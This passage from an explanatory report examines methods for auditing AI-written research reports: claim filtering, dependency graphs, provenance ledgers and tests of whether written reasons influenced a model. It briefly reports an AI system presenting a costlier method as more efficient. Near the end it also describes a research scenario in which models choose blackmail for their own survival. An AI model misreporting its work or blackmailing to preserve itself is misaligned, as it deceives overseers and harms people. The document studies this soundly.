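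The editor still has to choose the cut-off. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, derives it from a *calibration set* of similar answers that people have already checked. For each of these answers, one raises the permitted risk from zero, letting in more and more claims, and notes the risk at which the first bad claim gets in. Suppose that nine checked reports give these limits:

0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0

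If the editor keeps only claims with a risk below 0.4, all nine reports are free of errors. A tenth report can then contain an error only if its limit is lower than the other nine. If the ten reports are interchangeable, each is equally likely to have the lowest limit, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 10. An editor who accepts a 20% chance of error may use the second-lowest limit, 0.6, and keep more claims.

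In general, with *n* checked answers and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the *k*-th lowest limit, where

$$k=\lfloor \alpha(n+1)\rfloor .$$

For nine reports and an error rate of 5%, *k* is 0, so no limit is low enough and the only way to meet the guarantee is to delete everything.

On competition mathematics problems, the filter reached 90% factuality while keeping about 80% of the claims, and 85% factuality while keeping nearly 90% of them. Filtering each claim separately missed its targets under the stricter standard. Rubin-Toles and colleagues then gave the filtered solutions back to the model to fill in the gaps. With the 90% target, the model's error rate fell from 28% to 11%, whereas separate filtering lowered it to 17%.

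A filtered solution can be free of errors and still lack the final answer. At the same setting, only 64% of the error-free filtered solutions still contained a correct final answer. The filtered bus report would likewise contain four true statements but no advice about buses.

### What the 90% means

The guarantee is an average over many answers, so the chance that a particular report is clean may be higher or lower than 90%. Reports on obscure subjects, for example, may fail much more often than others. The guarantee also assumes that new answers resemble the calibration set. A cut-off chosen using checked reports on city buses may not hold for reports on hospital staffing, or after the city switches to another model. The guarantee also relies on the judgment of the people who checked the calibration set, because they decided which claims counted as factual.

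Longer answers are also harder to keep free of errors, because one bad claim makes the whole answer count as a failure. If errors were independent, an answer with seven claims would have a 90% chance of containing no bad claims when the error rate was 1.5% per claim. For an answer with 200 claims to have the same chance, the rate would have to be about 0.05%, or one bad claim in every 1,900. Deleting enough claims to reach that rate would leave very little of a long report.

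Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, show that strict targets already remove most claims from short answers. They kept Rubin-Toles and colleagues' filter but trained a program to score claims on several features instead of repetition alone. On 202 mathematics problems with a 97% target, their version kept an average of 1.76 out of 7.3 claims per problem, 141% more than the original's 0.73. At 98% and 99%, it deleted every claim because too few of the checked solutions contained errors to set a cut-off.

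The tests also showed a weakness in measuring doubt by how often a claim recurs across attempts. One solution used Vieta's formulas, a valid technique that the model rarely chose. All 12 of its claims were correct, but the original scoring kept none of them, while the trained scorer kept nine. In a report, the same weakness would count against any true finding that other attempts miss, such as the electricity company's letter if only one search in six found it.

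The trained scorer has a different weakness. Two of its most influential features, how well a claim connects to others in the graph and how late it comes in the solution, don't depend on what the claim says. Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that the scorer may do poorly on reasoning that is well structured but wrong, a description that fits the bus report.

The comparison does support using the graph. On the mathematics problems, a trained scorer that treated claims separately kept fewer claims than the filter that used a graph, even though that filter was untrained.

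*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) applies the same standard to scientific problems. Its system checks each claim as the model writes it, partly with fixed rules such as the conservation of energy. If a claim fails, the model tries again from the last verified point. With a 90% target, the system kept 80% of the claims, while separate filtering kept 65%.

But the graph seems to have added little. On a set of physics problems, the system was right 53.1% of the time without the graph and 50.1% with it. The share of scientifically valid output was also slightly higher without it (92.1% against 91.7%). On mathematics, the graph improved both figures by less than one point. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the retries and the scientific rules, and a report on buses has no rules equivalent to the conservation of energy.

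### How far this carries over to reports

Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw dependency graphs for biographies, but the graphs made no sense and contained loops. Mo and colleagues report the same failure in almost the same words, so it may not be a separate attempt. A biography is largely a list of facts that don't rest on one another, so it has few dependencies to graph. A research report falls between a biography and a proof in how much its claims depend on one another. GPT-4o also had trouble drawing graphs for longer solutions with many claims, and a report is longer than any of those solutions.

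The filter removes a claim if anything supporting it is removed. This treats all support as linked, as if every premise were needed, so the filter is too strict with claim 8, just as a truth maintenance system can be. Mathematical steps rarely have premises they could do without, so these tests were unlikely to reveal the problem.

Unstated premises also cause trouble for checkers. A strict checker would reject claim 8, along with most other recommendations in most reports, while a lenient one would supply the missing premise without reporting it. ARES grades support instead of answering yes or no, but an auditor who saw a score of 0.6 for claim 8 would still not know that the purchase price is missing.

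Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to an auditor's work in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* They collected 2,790 trajectories from research agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and divided each into stretches with a single aim, such as one search or one comparison. Two language models flagged possible errors, and seven human experts confirmed, changed or added to them, each spending more than 300 hours on the work. The experts found errors in 68% of the trajectories, and in 37% of those that reached the right answer.

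Wang and colleagues then built an auditing system called DRIFT. It first reads the whole trajectory and lists the claims, recording where each one appears, where the agent first relies on it and which later parts use it. Next, it grades the evidence for each important claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Finally, it traces the poorly supported claims forward and marks where the agent committed to them or built on them.

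In the bus case, an agent that searches for "depot 2 megawatts" is only exploring, so DRIFT would not mark the search. Once the agent divides 2,000 kilowatts by 50, it is relying on the figure. If nothing in the trajectory supports the figure, DRIFT should grade its support as missing and mark both the division and the later conclusion about overnight charging. The "weak" grade also suits reports better than a test of strict deduction does, because a claim with partial evidence counts as an error only if the agent treats it as settled.

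On 1,000 of these trajectories, DRIFT was up to 30 percentage points better at locating errors, including the first one, than other approaches, such as having a model read the whole record and list the faulty parts. This is encouraging, since the errors were real and the material was not mathematical. But 30 points is the largest gain among several models and measures, so the typical gain is smaller. Wang and colleagues also selected trajectories with clear errors that a reader could verify from the record. Since every trajectory contained at least one error, the test did not measure how often DRIFT would report errors in a trajectory that had none.

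The agents also answered questions with short answers, so the tests didn't cover long reports, where an early claim can support a much later one. And DRIFT needs the trajectory, so someone with only the finished report can't use it.

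## Systems that record what each claim rests on

DRIFT works out what an agent relied on by reading the trajectory after the agent has finished. A program can also rebuild the dependency graph from the report alone, as systems for diagramming ordinary arguments do. Or the agent can record each link as it works and deliver the graph with the report.

Rebuilding works on any report, including those that people write. But a rebuilt graph can contain only what is in the text. If the bus report cites a web page about the depot as its source for the 2 megawatts, the graph will show a claim with a source. It won't show that the agent also opened the electricity company's letter and ignored it, or that the agent never looked up the price of a grid upgrade. The program may also miss arrows or invent them, and even careful readers disagree about where the arrows go.

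An agent that records what each claim rests on can keep the exact passage it read and the calculation it ran. The record will still lack any influence the agent didn't register, such as the effect of "2 megawatts" on its choice of searches. Nobody can add such a record to a report that already exists.

Some designs also use the record to decide which claims to accept. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model drafts claims and a program with fixed rules decides which ones enter the official record. Each claim needs either a link to evidence or the label "assumption", which a person must approve. Claim 1 would therefore reach the city as an assumption, unless the model attached an irrelevant page from an approved collection. The rules check that a link exists and that the source is of a permitted kind, but not that the source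 supports the claim. The paper gives worked examples but no measurements.

*ProCARE* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches in one evaluation. Its system analyses medical records and admits a claim into its report only with a certificate that points to the result and code behind it. Rival systems keep no certificates, so the researchers rebuilt the links between those systems' claims and evidence from code, logs and reports. They then checked every system's claims against the results of the code, without assuming that ProCARE's certificates were correct. On 36 tasks about liver-cancer patients, ProCARE's conclusions were easier to trace. Some of that advantage could come from links that the rebuilding missed, and the researchers acknowledge that their checks still use rules derived from ProCARE's description of the data.

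### Measuring how much of a report a reader can trace

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that agents should record what each claim rests on from the start. Their main example is The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. Its task was to reduce the resources needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, but accuracy rose, and its paper presented this as better efficiency. The logs showed which code had run but not why the system had treated higher accuracy as better efficiency, and outside evaluators spent hours working out what had happened.

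Rasheed and colleagues conclude that checking afterwards can't recover missing reasoning. They don't test this, and their example only partly supports it. In that example, the evaluators never learned the system's reasons, but they found the error afterwards.

The proposed graph contains sources, reasoning steps and claims. Arrows lead from sources through reasoning steps to claims, and each arrow has a type: supports, contradicts, refines or prerequisite. A supporting arrow also has a strength between 0 and 1. No arrow may leave a claim, which is awkward for a report whose claims build on one another. "40 buses can charge at once" would have to appear twice, as a claim in the text and as a reasoning step leading to claim 5. An auditor who doubts the sentence in the report must first find the matching reasoning step.

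Four measures describe how easy the result is to check. The first is provenance coverage, the share of claims with a complete path back to sources:

$$PCov=\frac{\text{claims with a complete path}}{\text{all claims}}$$

The proposal doesn't define "complete", and the bus report's score depends heavily on the definition:

| Meaning of "complete" | Claims that pass | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Every branch beneath the claim ends in a source | 2, 4, 6, 7 | 4/8 = 50% |
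| At least one branch ends in a source | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 7/8 = 88% |

Claim 3 rests on both the article about chargers and the grid figure, but the looser definition passes it because of the article alone. An auditor should therefore require the stricter definition.

The second measure, provenance soundness, is the share of citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough to pass a chosen threshold. If the bus report's four citations are all good, its soundness is 100%. Claim 1 doesn't lower the score because it cites nothing. If the model then cites the depot page for claim 1, although the page doesn't mention the grid, coverage rises from 50% to 100% on the stricter definition, while soundness falls only to 4/5, or 80%. The bad citation makes the report look almost completely traceable, so neither number is much use alone. Rasheed and colleagues similarly call coverage necessary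 but insufficient.

Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts among its sources that an agent reports. An agent that read the electricity company's letter and hid the disagreement would score zero on that conflict. An agent that never found the letter would have no conflict to report, so the measure can't detect a search the agent never ran.

The last measure is audit effort, the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim using the graph and the cited sources. Rasheed and colleagues would call an agent auditable only if checking takes far less effort than the research itself. As an easier substitute for timing experts, they suggest counting the steps and sources beneath each claim. Claim 1 in the bus report has nothing beneath it, so this count would rate it the easiest claim in the report to verify, even though an expert couldn't verify it from the record at all.

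All of this is a proposal. The paper illustrates three of the measures on one invented example with four sources and three claims. Adding explicit reasoning steps to that example raises coverage from 0.33 to 1 and soundness from 0.25 to 1. Rasheed and colleagues didn't run an agent that records such a graph, and they didn't time any experts.

### What happens when someone withdraws a source

A source can also be discredited after the report is finished, as Deloitte's invented books were. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger that updates the status of claims when their evidence changes. The ledger uses a simple form of truth maintenance, with statuses suited to research. It applies each change completely or not at all, so a crash can't leave only some of the claims updated.

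A claim in the ledger can have several *sufficient sets* of evidence, each of which would be enough. It can also have *required premises*, which it needs whichever set it uses. A third category covers things that aren't evidence but whose change calls for a new check, such as the version of a program. If $\mathcal{S}(c)$ is the family of sufficient sets for claim *c*, and $R(c)$ and $D(c)$ are its required premises and other dependencies, the claim is live when

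$$\big(\exists S\in\mathcal{S}(c)\ \ \forall e\in S:\ \text{live}(e)\big)\ \wedge\ \big(\forall e\in R(c)\cup D(c):\ \text{live}(e)\big).$$

At least one set must be intact, along with everything the claim always needs. A live claim with accepted evidence is "supported", or "contested" if there is also live evidence against it. A claim with no accepted evidence is "unsupported". A claim is "stale" if it had a recorded basis and has lost a necessary part of it.

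A claim marked unsupported needs a source. A claim marked stale may already have influenced someone who read an earlier version, so the auditor should also ask who acted on it.

Suppose the model had cited a brochure for the 2 megawatts. An official then adds the electricity company's letter, which gives 0.5 megawatts, and a charging log showing that each bus needs only two hours. Later the official finds that the brochure describes another depot and withdraws the brochure. The table tracks four claims, including the invented electricity price.

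| Claim | Recorded basis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 2 megawatts | Brochure; the letter contradicts it | Contested | Stale |
| 3: 40 buses at once | Brochure and charger article together | Supported | Stale |
| 5: Whole fleet overnight | Always the charger article and fleet list, plus either the brochure or the letter and log together | Supported | Supported |
| Electricity price | None | Unsupported | Unsupported |

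Claim 5 survives because its second set is intact. If the official also withdrew the charging log, claim 5 would become stale. Withdrawing the fleet list would also make it stale, even with both sets intact, because the claim always depends on the number of buses. The ledger also blocks any sentence in the report that states a stale claim until someone corrects it.

Claim 3 was "supported" at the start, even though the letter already contradicted the figure behind it. The ledger has no links between claims, so the letter counts against claim 3 only if someone registers it there as well. The official must also list the brochure separately under every claim that uses it, and could easily forget one in a report with hundreds of claims.

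Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of forgotten links by generating artificial research projects, deleting some of the recorded links at random, and then withdrawing evidence. With 5% of the links missing, 17.2% of the statements that the ledger should have blocked got through, and with 10% missing, 24.2% did. The ledger gave no warning because it had no way to detect the missing links.

Extra links were dangerous too. Adding 10% false supporting links let 23.4% of the invalid statements through, because a false link looks like another basis for the claim. For an auditor, an extra link only means an unnecessary check, but when a program decides which claims survive, the link can keep a bad claim in the report.

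With every link correctly recorded, the ledger flagged every claim that had lost its basis, and no others, across 815 withdrawals of evidence. A version that treated each piece of evidence as enough by itself found only 20.5% of those claims. Another method, which flagged everything downstream of the withdrawn evidence, found them all but also flagged 30.3% of the sound claims that had an alternative basis. These results show that the program follows its rules, but they don't show that the rules suit real research, because the same researchers designed the artificial projects.

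The most realistic test used 13 real corrections from nine scientific software projects, such as a change to how a program calculates variance. In all 13 cases, the claim lost its support when the old result was replaced and regained it once the new result had passed its checks. But the developers wrote the claims and links themselves, and a scripted program stood in for the research agent. Kumar and colleagues have planned a study with at least 60 corrections and independent annotators, but haven't run it. The ledger's protection depends on how often a real agent records the right links, which nobody knows yet.

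Computing time seems a smaller problem. On a laptop, one withdrawal from an archive of 100,000 claims, each with a piece of evidence and a decision, took 65 seconds. Following the links took about 0.2 seconds, and checking and saving the whole archive took most of the rest. A single report would need far less time.

### Tying numbers to calculations

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, built a recording agent for data analysis and tested it much more thoroughly. The agent answers questions by writing and running Python code. The system tracks which variables went into each result, and the agent adds claims with two commands:

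- *Bind* turns a result into a claim. The agent writes a sentence with a gap, such as "{n} buses can charge at once", and names the variable that fills it. The system rejects sentences without a gap.
- *Infer* derives a new claim from earlier ones. The agent lists the premises and writes down its reasoning.

When the agent submits its answer, the system keeps everything that leads to the final claims and drops the rest. In one example, the agent must choose which of three warehouses to restock. Warehouse A has 120 items and uses 30 a day, so it will run out in four days, but a delivery takes six days. The other two have enough stock to last until their deliveries. The agent binds the figures for A and infers that A should be restocked first. A reader who doubts the advice can check the table, the division, the wording or the final step separately.

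Binding prevents the agent from miscopying a number, but it doesn't guarantee that the number came from data. None of the checks Jin and colleagues describe would stop an agent from typing "grid_kw = 2000" into its code, dividing by 50, and binding the result to claim 3. But the record would contain that line, so an auditor could see that the 2000 didn't come from a file.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to use these commands. They rewarded it for code that ran, for inferences that another language model judged valid, and for good final answers. They compared it with other agents on four benchmarks of 100 to about 700 questions each. The model scored 73.7 overall, and the best rival, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5, scored 73.2.

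A language model measured traceability by splitting each answer into claims and judging whether the system's own record supported them. VeriGraph's record supported 87.6% of its claims, about 9 points more than the best rival, a GPT-5.4 agent at 78.5%. The 14-point lead that the paper reports is over the Claude agent.

The comparison also favours VeriGraph somewhat. For the other agents, the judge had to find support in a long transcript of thoughts, code and output. For VeriGraph, it looked at the claims in the graph, which the system uses to compose its answers. A high score therefore mostly shows that the answer matches the graph, whose claims may still be false.

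In one test version, Jin and colleagues left out the training on complete tasks. The model's traceability rose to 95.0%, but its score on questions about tables fell from 73.6 to 6.2. Its record supported the claims it made, but those claims rarely answered the question.

The benchmark closest to report writing consists of open-ended research tasks on payment data. VeriGraph scored 3.3 out of 5 on it for content, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.8 without running any code. Jin and colleagues think the judge gave higher scores to flowing prose. That may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the content score is supposed to measure correctness and completeness.

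### Setting a source aside

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses a language model to rebuild arguments from finished documents. It extracts claims, evidence and the other parts of Toulmin's scheme, including unstated warrants. The extracted graph stays fixed, and the reader works on a separate copy. The model can suggest changes to that copy, but only the reader can accept them.

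The reader can set a piece of evidence aside to see what support remains, and the system then marks any earlier summary as out of date. Vink and colleagues demonstrate this with a lawsuit over a mass shooting in Texas. The question is whether the Air Force caused the deaths by failing to report the gunman's criminal record, which allowed him to buy guns. A fictional lawyer loads six documents, finds that most of the evidence supports the claim, and then sets aside everything from an inspector general's report. This removes half of the supporting items, and most of the rest come from the trial court's findings and the government's own brief.

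This quickly shows how much an argument depends on one document. But the court's findings would count as separate support even if the court had taken its facts from the inspector general.

Another scenario shows why it helps to write down unstated premises. A researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and finds 16 items of evidence for the claim, 12 of them from studies in mice, and 4 against. The premise that results in mice carry over to patients appears in none of the sources, so GroundWork marks it as inferred. In the one large clinical trial, tumours responded in 27.7% of patients who received the drug with an existing therapy, compared with 36.0% of those who received the existing therapy alone. The researcher narrows the claim to mice.

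Vink and colleagues wrote these scenarios themselves. They also demonstrated the system to four professionals from their own networks, in sessions of about an hour. The professionals recognised the structure from their own work. A lawyer pointed out that a supreme court ruling outweighs any number of lower ones, which a count of supporting items can't show. A data analyst worried about handing over the sorting of documents, because sorting them is part of how the analyst comes to understand them. The researchers didn't compare GroundWork with another tool or measure whether anyone reached better conclusions.

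Vink and colleagues say that GroundWork has limited support for claims that hold only under some condition. This matters for the bus report because whether claim 8 holds without claim 5 depends on whether the city would pay for a grid upgrade.

### A complete record of a bad inference

The main objection to all these systems is that a claim can have a complete record and still not follow from it. In VeriGraph's own demonstration, for example, the agent analysed 138,236 card payments and inferred that fraud was concentrated in certain places. Its three premises were that customers disputed 42.28% of payments with processing code G, 10.65% of credit-card payments, and 10.00% of payments made at one restaurant with one brand of card. In its recorded reasoning, the agent stated that these findings "independently" identify risky payments.

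The premises aren't independent. Of the 25,463 payments with code G, 42.28% were disputed, or about 10,770. The 7.79% dispute rate for all payments also gives about 10,770 disputes, so practically every disputed payment had code G. Every disputed payment was also a credit-card payment, because other cards had no disputes. The first two premises therefore count the same disputes, and the third counts some of them again. Each figure is properly linked to its calculation, but the agent made an error in combining them.

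The designers of these systems don't say they prevent false claims. Jin and colleagues write that their check on bound claims enforces "provenance, not semantic truth", but argue that the graph at least lets a reader locate the faulty step. Kumar and colleagues label as "verified" only what a program can confirm, such as an unchanged file or a successful run, and leave people to judge scientific validity. Vink and colleagues warn that an explicit argument isn't necessarily correct.

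The payments example partly supports them, because the record contains all the figures needed to find the mistake, but somebody still has to do the multiplication. Jin and colleagues present this inference as easy for a reviewer to audit and don't mention the overlap. The four measures that Rasheed and colleagues propose wouldn't reveal it either. Soundness compares claims with the sources they cite, and none of the four scores the reasoning steps in between.

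A recorded link also shows only what the system recorded as its premises, which may not be what influenced the model, even if the recording happened during the work. Like GPT-4 with its prime numbers, an agent could decide to recommend new buses first and then register claims 5, 6 and 7 as its reasons. If those claims are true and sufficient, the recommendation is still justified. The difference between recorded and actual influences matters more when an auditor wants to know where else an error spread, because a figure that influenced the agent's searches but wasn't recorded as a premise has no link for the auditor to follow.

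## Auditing a long report with limited time

Most reports don't include a record of what each claim is based on, so an auditor has to trace the links by hand. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Greenberg did this for a single belief in the medical literature.

### One medical belief traced by hand

Inclusion body myositis is a disease that weakens the muscles. Greenberg examined the belief that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 with statements about whether this protein or its precursors are abnormally present in the muscle, then collected all 675 citations behind those statements and drew the papers as points and the citations as links. A second investigator checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including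 all those with original data.

Greenberg compared ten papers that reported original data on the question. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and the other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres.

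The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. The laboratory's reputation doesn't explain this, because two of the other six came from the same laboratory as the four.

Most authors also reached the data through reviews. Of the chains of citations linking one paper to another, 63% run through one review, and 95% run through four reviews by the same research group. None of the four contained original data on the question. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive chains grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The second figure exaggerates the growth because a new paper that cites an old review adds no measurements by doing so, but it adds a chain for every chain that already led on from that review.

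Some claims also changed as they spread. One paper had found no β amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and the protein in only a "few fibres" of the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the belief, and over the next ten years those citations grew into 7,848 supportive chains. A related claim that the protein appears before other damage began as a hypothesis, but later papers stated it as fact. Nine of the 37 citations for that claim were to papers that didn't address the timing. An author who trusted one of these papers could reason soundly from it and still repeat the error.

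Greenberg then simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical papers available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers ranked among the most authoritative in that simulation. The simulation shows how the papers would have ranked, but not what doctors would have believed. Greenberg also studied only one belief and didn't test whether it was true.

Two later studies found similar patterns elsewhere. According to *Selective citation in scientific literature*, papers that reported harm from the chemical bisphenol A were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that didn't. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network built from 51 studies of a type of lung surgery, in which a paper that questioned the operation received only two citations.

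A reader with one afternoon could learn more from Greenberg's ten data papers than from the other 232. But the reader would probably not find all ten by following citations, because only 6% of the 214 citations lead to a critical paper. An auditor therefore needs to run at least one new search as well as trace the report's sources. In the bus case, for example, no citation in the report leads to the electricity company's letter.

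### Deciding what to check first

Checking one claim in a research report can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of claims, as Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact*. They asked PhD-level specialists to check model-written reports in their own fields. Because the specialists couldn't check everything, the researchers chose 40 claims per report, favouring those that were important and likely to be wrong. They also mixed in hidden test claims with known answers, and had introduced an error into four-fifths of these claims.

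The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Given the mix of claims in the test, they must have missed between a quarter and a half of the introduced errors. They then reviewed evidence from increasingly capable AI checkers, and after four rounds their accuracy reached 90.9%. By then they had also looked at the claims several times, so repeated review may explain part of the improvement. Either way, an auditor shouldn't assume that one careful look is enough to judge a claim correctly.

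A dependency graph gives a simple way to choose where to look. For each leaf claim *i*, the auditor estimates the probability $p_i$ that it is wrong, counts the claims $d_i$ that depend on it, and multiplies:

$$\text{priority}_i=p_i\times d_i.$$

The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Leaf claim | Chance it is wrong | Dependent claims | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 2-megawatt connection | 0.30 | 3 (claims 3, 5, 8) | 0.90 |
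| 2: 50-kilowatt chargers | 0.05 | 3 (claims 3, 5, 8) | 0.15 |
| 4: 38 buses | 0.05 | 2 (claims 5, 8) | 0.10 |
| 6: Lower running costs | 0.10 | 1 (claim 8) | 0.10 |
| 7: Residents want quiet | 0.10 | 1 (claim 8) | 0.10 |

The auditor should call the electricity company first. Claim 1 keeps the highest priority unless its chance of being wrong is below 5%, so the exact probability hardly matters. For a figure without a source, 30% is a low estimate, and 70% would raise the claim's priority to 2.1.

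The time each check takes can change the order. If the phone call for claim 1 takes ten minutes and looking up the fleet list for claim 4 takes one, the value per minute is 0.09 for claim 1 and 0.10 for claim 4.

The calculation fails when several errors have the same cause. Suppose claims 2 and 4 both come from one document, which has a 5% chance of describing another depot. The table lists them as two small, separate risks. But if the auditor finds that the number of buses is wrong for this reason, the charger size is almost certainly wrong too, and its priority rises from 0.15 to nearly 3. It is better to treat the document as a leaf. Five claims rest on it (2, 3, 4, 5 and 8), so its priority is 0.25. Greenberg's four supportive papers are a real example, since a flaw in one laboratory's methods could have affected all of them.

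It also overstates the harm when a conclusion has other support. For example, if the charging log also supports claim 5, claims 5 and 8 still stand without claim 1, and claim 1's priority falls to 0.30. Claim 8 would also keep some support without claim 7, though the table counts it as a full dependent of claim 7.

Missing links lower the priority of claims that deserve attention. If the arrow from claim 3 to claim 5 is missing, claim 1 again seems to have only one dependent. The invented electricity price has no dependents, so its priority is zero no matter how likely it is to be wrong. Counting each claim as one of its own dependents fixes that case, but it doesn't help with the purchase price of the buses, which the report never mentions.

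The table also covers only leaf claims, but an inference can fail even when all its premises are true, so the auditor can give inferences a priority too. The step from claims 5, 6 and 7 to the recommendation leaves out the cost of the buses, so one might give it a 50% chance of failing. Because it affects one claim, its priority is 0.50, second only to the grid figure.

### Whether diagrams help people find errors

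An auditor could do this work from the text or from a diagram. The most direct comparison is by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They gave 125 students ten solutions each to grade-school math problems. Each solution had four to seven steps, and nine of the ten contained a planted error. Each student saw one of four formats: plain text, text with highlighted steps, lines of code, or a graph of steps and the links between them.

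| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The improvement over plain text is large, but the links in the graph may not have caused it. All three new formats also added colours, a summary of the problem and controls for moving through the solution. Readers' accuracy in judging solutions didn't differ significantly among the three, so highlighted text may work about as well as a graph. The differences in time between pairs of formats weren't significant either.

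Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. The test therefore barely measures false alarms, which would waste a lot of an auditor's time in a report whose claims are mostly sound. Zhou and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy, for finding the step and for time, which looks like a copying mistake.

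Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, compared diagrams and texts more cleanly, because both contained the same reasoning. Their 204 participants each answered 15 puzzles. Some participants had verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects, and the others had puzzles made of shapes. For each puzzle, they gave a first answer, read a model's explanation and then gave a final answer. Five of the explanations argued for a wrong answer.

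On hard verbal puzzles, people who saw a diagram followed the wrong explanation 20 percentage points less often than people who read the text, and replaced the wrong answer with the right one 18 points more often. On easy verbal puzzles, the diagram made no reliable difference. On shape puzzles, people who saw a diagram corrected the model's errors 23 points less often. Wang and colleagues think this happened because the diagram turned visual patterns back into abstract statements that people then had to compare with the picture.

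Participants were less satisfied with diagrams on verbal puzzles, where the diagrams helped, and more satisfied with them on shape puzzles. A company that chose a format by asking its auditors which one they liked could therefore easily pick the worse one. The benefit on verbal puzzles came mainly from people who said they enjoy effortful thinking.

People who trust a model less don't always check its text more. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits a model's answer into claims, matches them with evidence in scientific papers and marks the unsupported ones. In an experiment, 26 researchers edited model-written text, once with this tool and once with ordinary citations. They trusted the model less when they used the tool, but they changed about as much of its text. They found the tool cluttered and were short of time. The sample was small, and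 the amount of editing is only a rough sign of how many errors they found.

*When the Chain Breaks* diagrams chains of thought closer to the length of a report, with dozens of steps and sometimes more than a hundred. In a survey of nine experienced users, four said they couldn't trace premises to conclusions in the plain text. The 16 people who later tried the diagrams found them useful, but the researchers didn't measure whether the diagrams helped them catch more errors.

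None of these experiments gave people a dependency graph of a long research report. The best results come from problems that take about a minute to check and have diagrams that fit on a screen. A graph with 300 claims might help more, because nobody can remember that many links, or it might be as unreadable as the 37-foot chart one of the law students drew.

### Whether the written reasons influenced the model

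Like an agent's recorded premises, the reasons written in a report may not be what influenced the model. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, test influence by rewriting history. They go back to one sentence in a chain of thought and have the model write the rest again, many times, with and without that sentence. For the bus report, the test would go like this:

1. Keep the text up to and including "the connection delivers 2 megawatts", and have the model finish the report 100 times.
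2. Cut the text just before that sentence, and have the model continue another 100 times, so that it writes a new sentence in the same place.
3. Discard the continuations whose new sentence means nearly the same as the old one.
4. Compare the final recommendations in the two groups.

Suppose 90 of the first 100 reports recommend new buses next year. In the second group, 60 have a different sentence, perhaps that the capacity is unknown, and 24 of those 60 recommend the buses. The grid figure has then raised the rate from 40% to 90%. Bogdan and colleagues express the size of the change as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

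$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.9}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1}\approx0.75.$$

A result of 0 would mean that the sentence made no difference to the recommendation.

They applied the test to a 14-billion-parameter model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt influenced the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. A calculation often follows almost automatically from an earlier decision, so the model redoes the calculation if someone removes it. Plans and doubts are usually in the trajectory rather than the finished report, which makes the report harder to audit on its own.

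The test takes a lot of compute. The 20 chains of thought averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Running a hundred continuations from every sentence means about 14,400 per chain. If each is half as long as the original on average, the model has to write about 30 million tokens to analyse one chain. An auditor could avoid most of that by testing only the one or two claims with the highest priority. But a research agent would also have to repeat its searches in each continuation, and some of the pages may have changed since the original run.

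Some methods take less computation than rewriting sentences. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model from using one sentence and measured how its predictions for each later sentence changed. This requires access to the model's internals. The resulting map of links correlated only weakly with the one from rewriting (0.20 on average), though the correlation rose to 0.34 for sentences close together, where direct influence is more likely. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes another method that avoids rewriting. It measures how earlier parts of the text affected the sentences that the model actually wrote.

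Deleting a sentence once is often not enough, because the model may make the same point again two sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept rewriting until the idea stayed out of the text. In their test scenario, where a model can blackmail someone, the models often wrote sentences that seemed to state a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences were easy to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence.

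Similarly, the bus report could cite the residents' wish for quiet as a reason even if the model would have recommended the buses without it. The reason could still be a good one for the city.

Macar and colleagues also found that changing a chain of thought with sentences from a person, another model or another context had little effect on the final decision. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail entirely. This is another reason to doubt that models recover from their own errors as well as they recover from planted ones.

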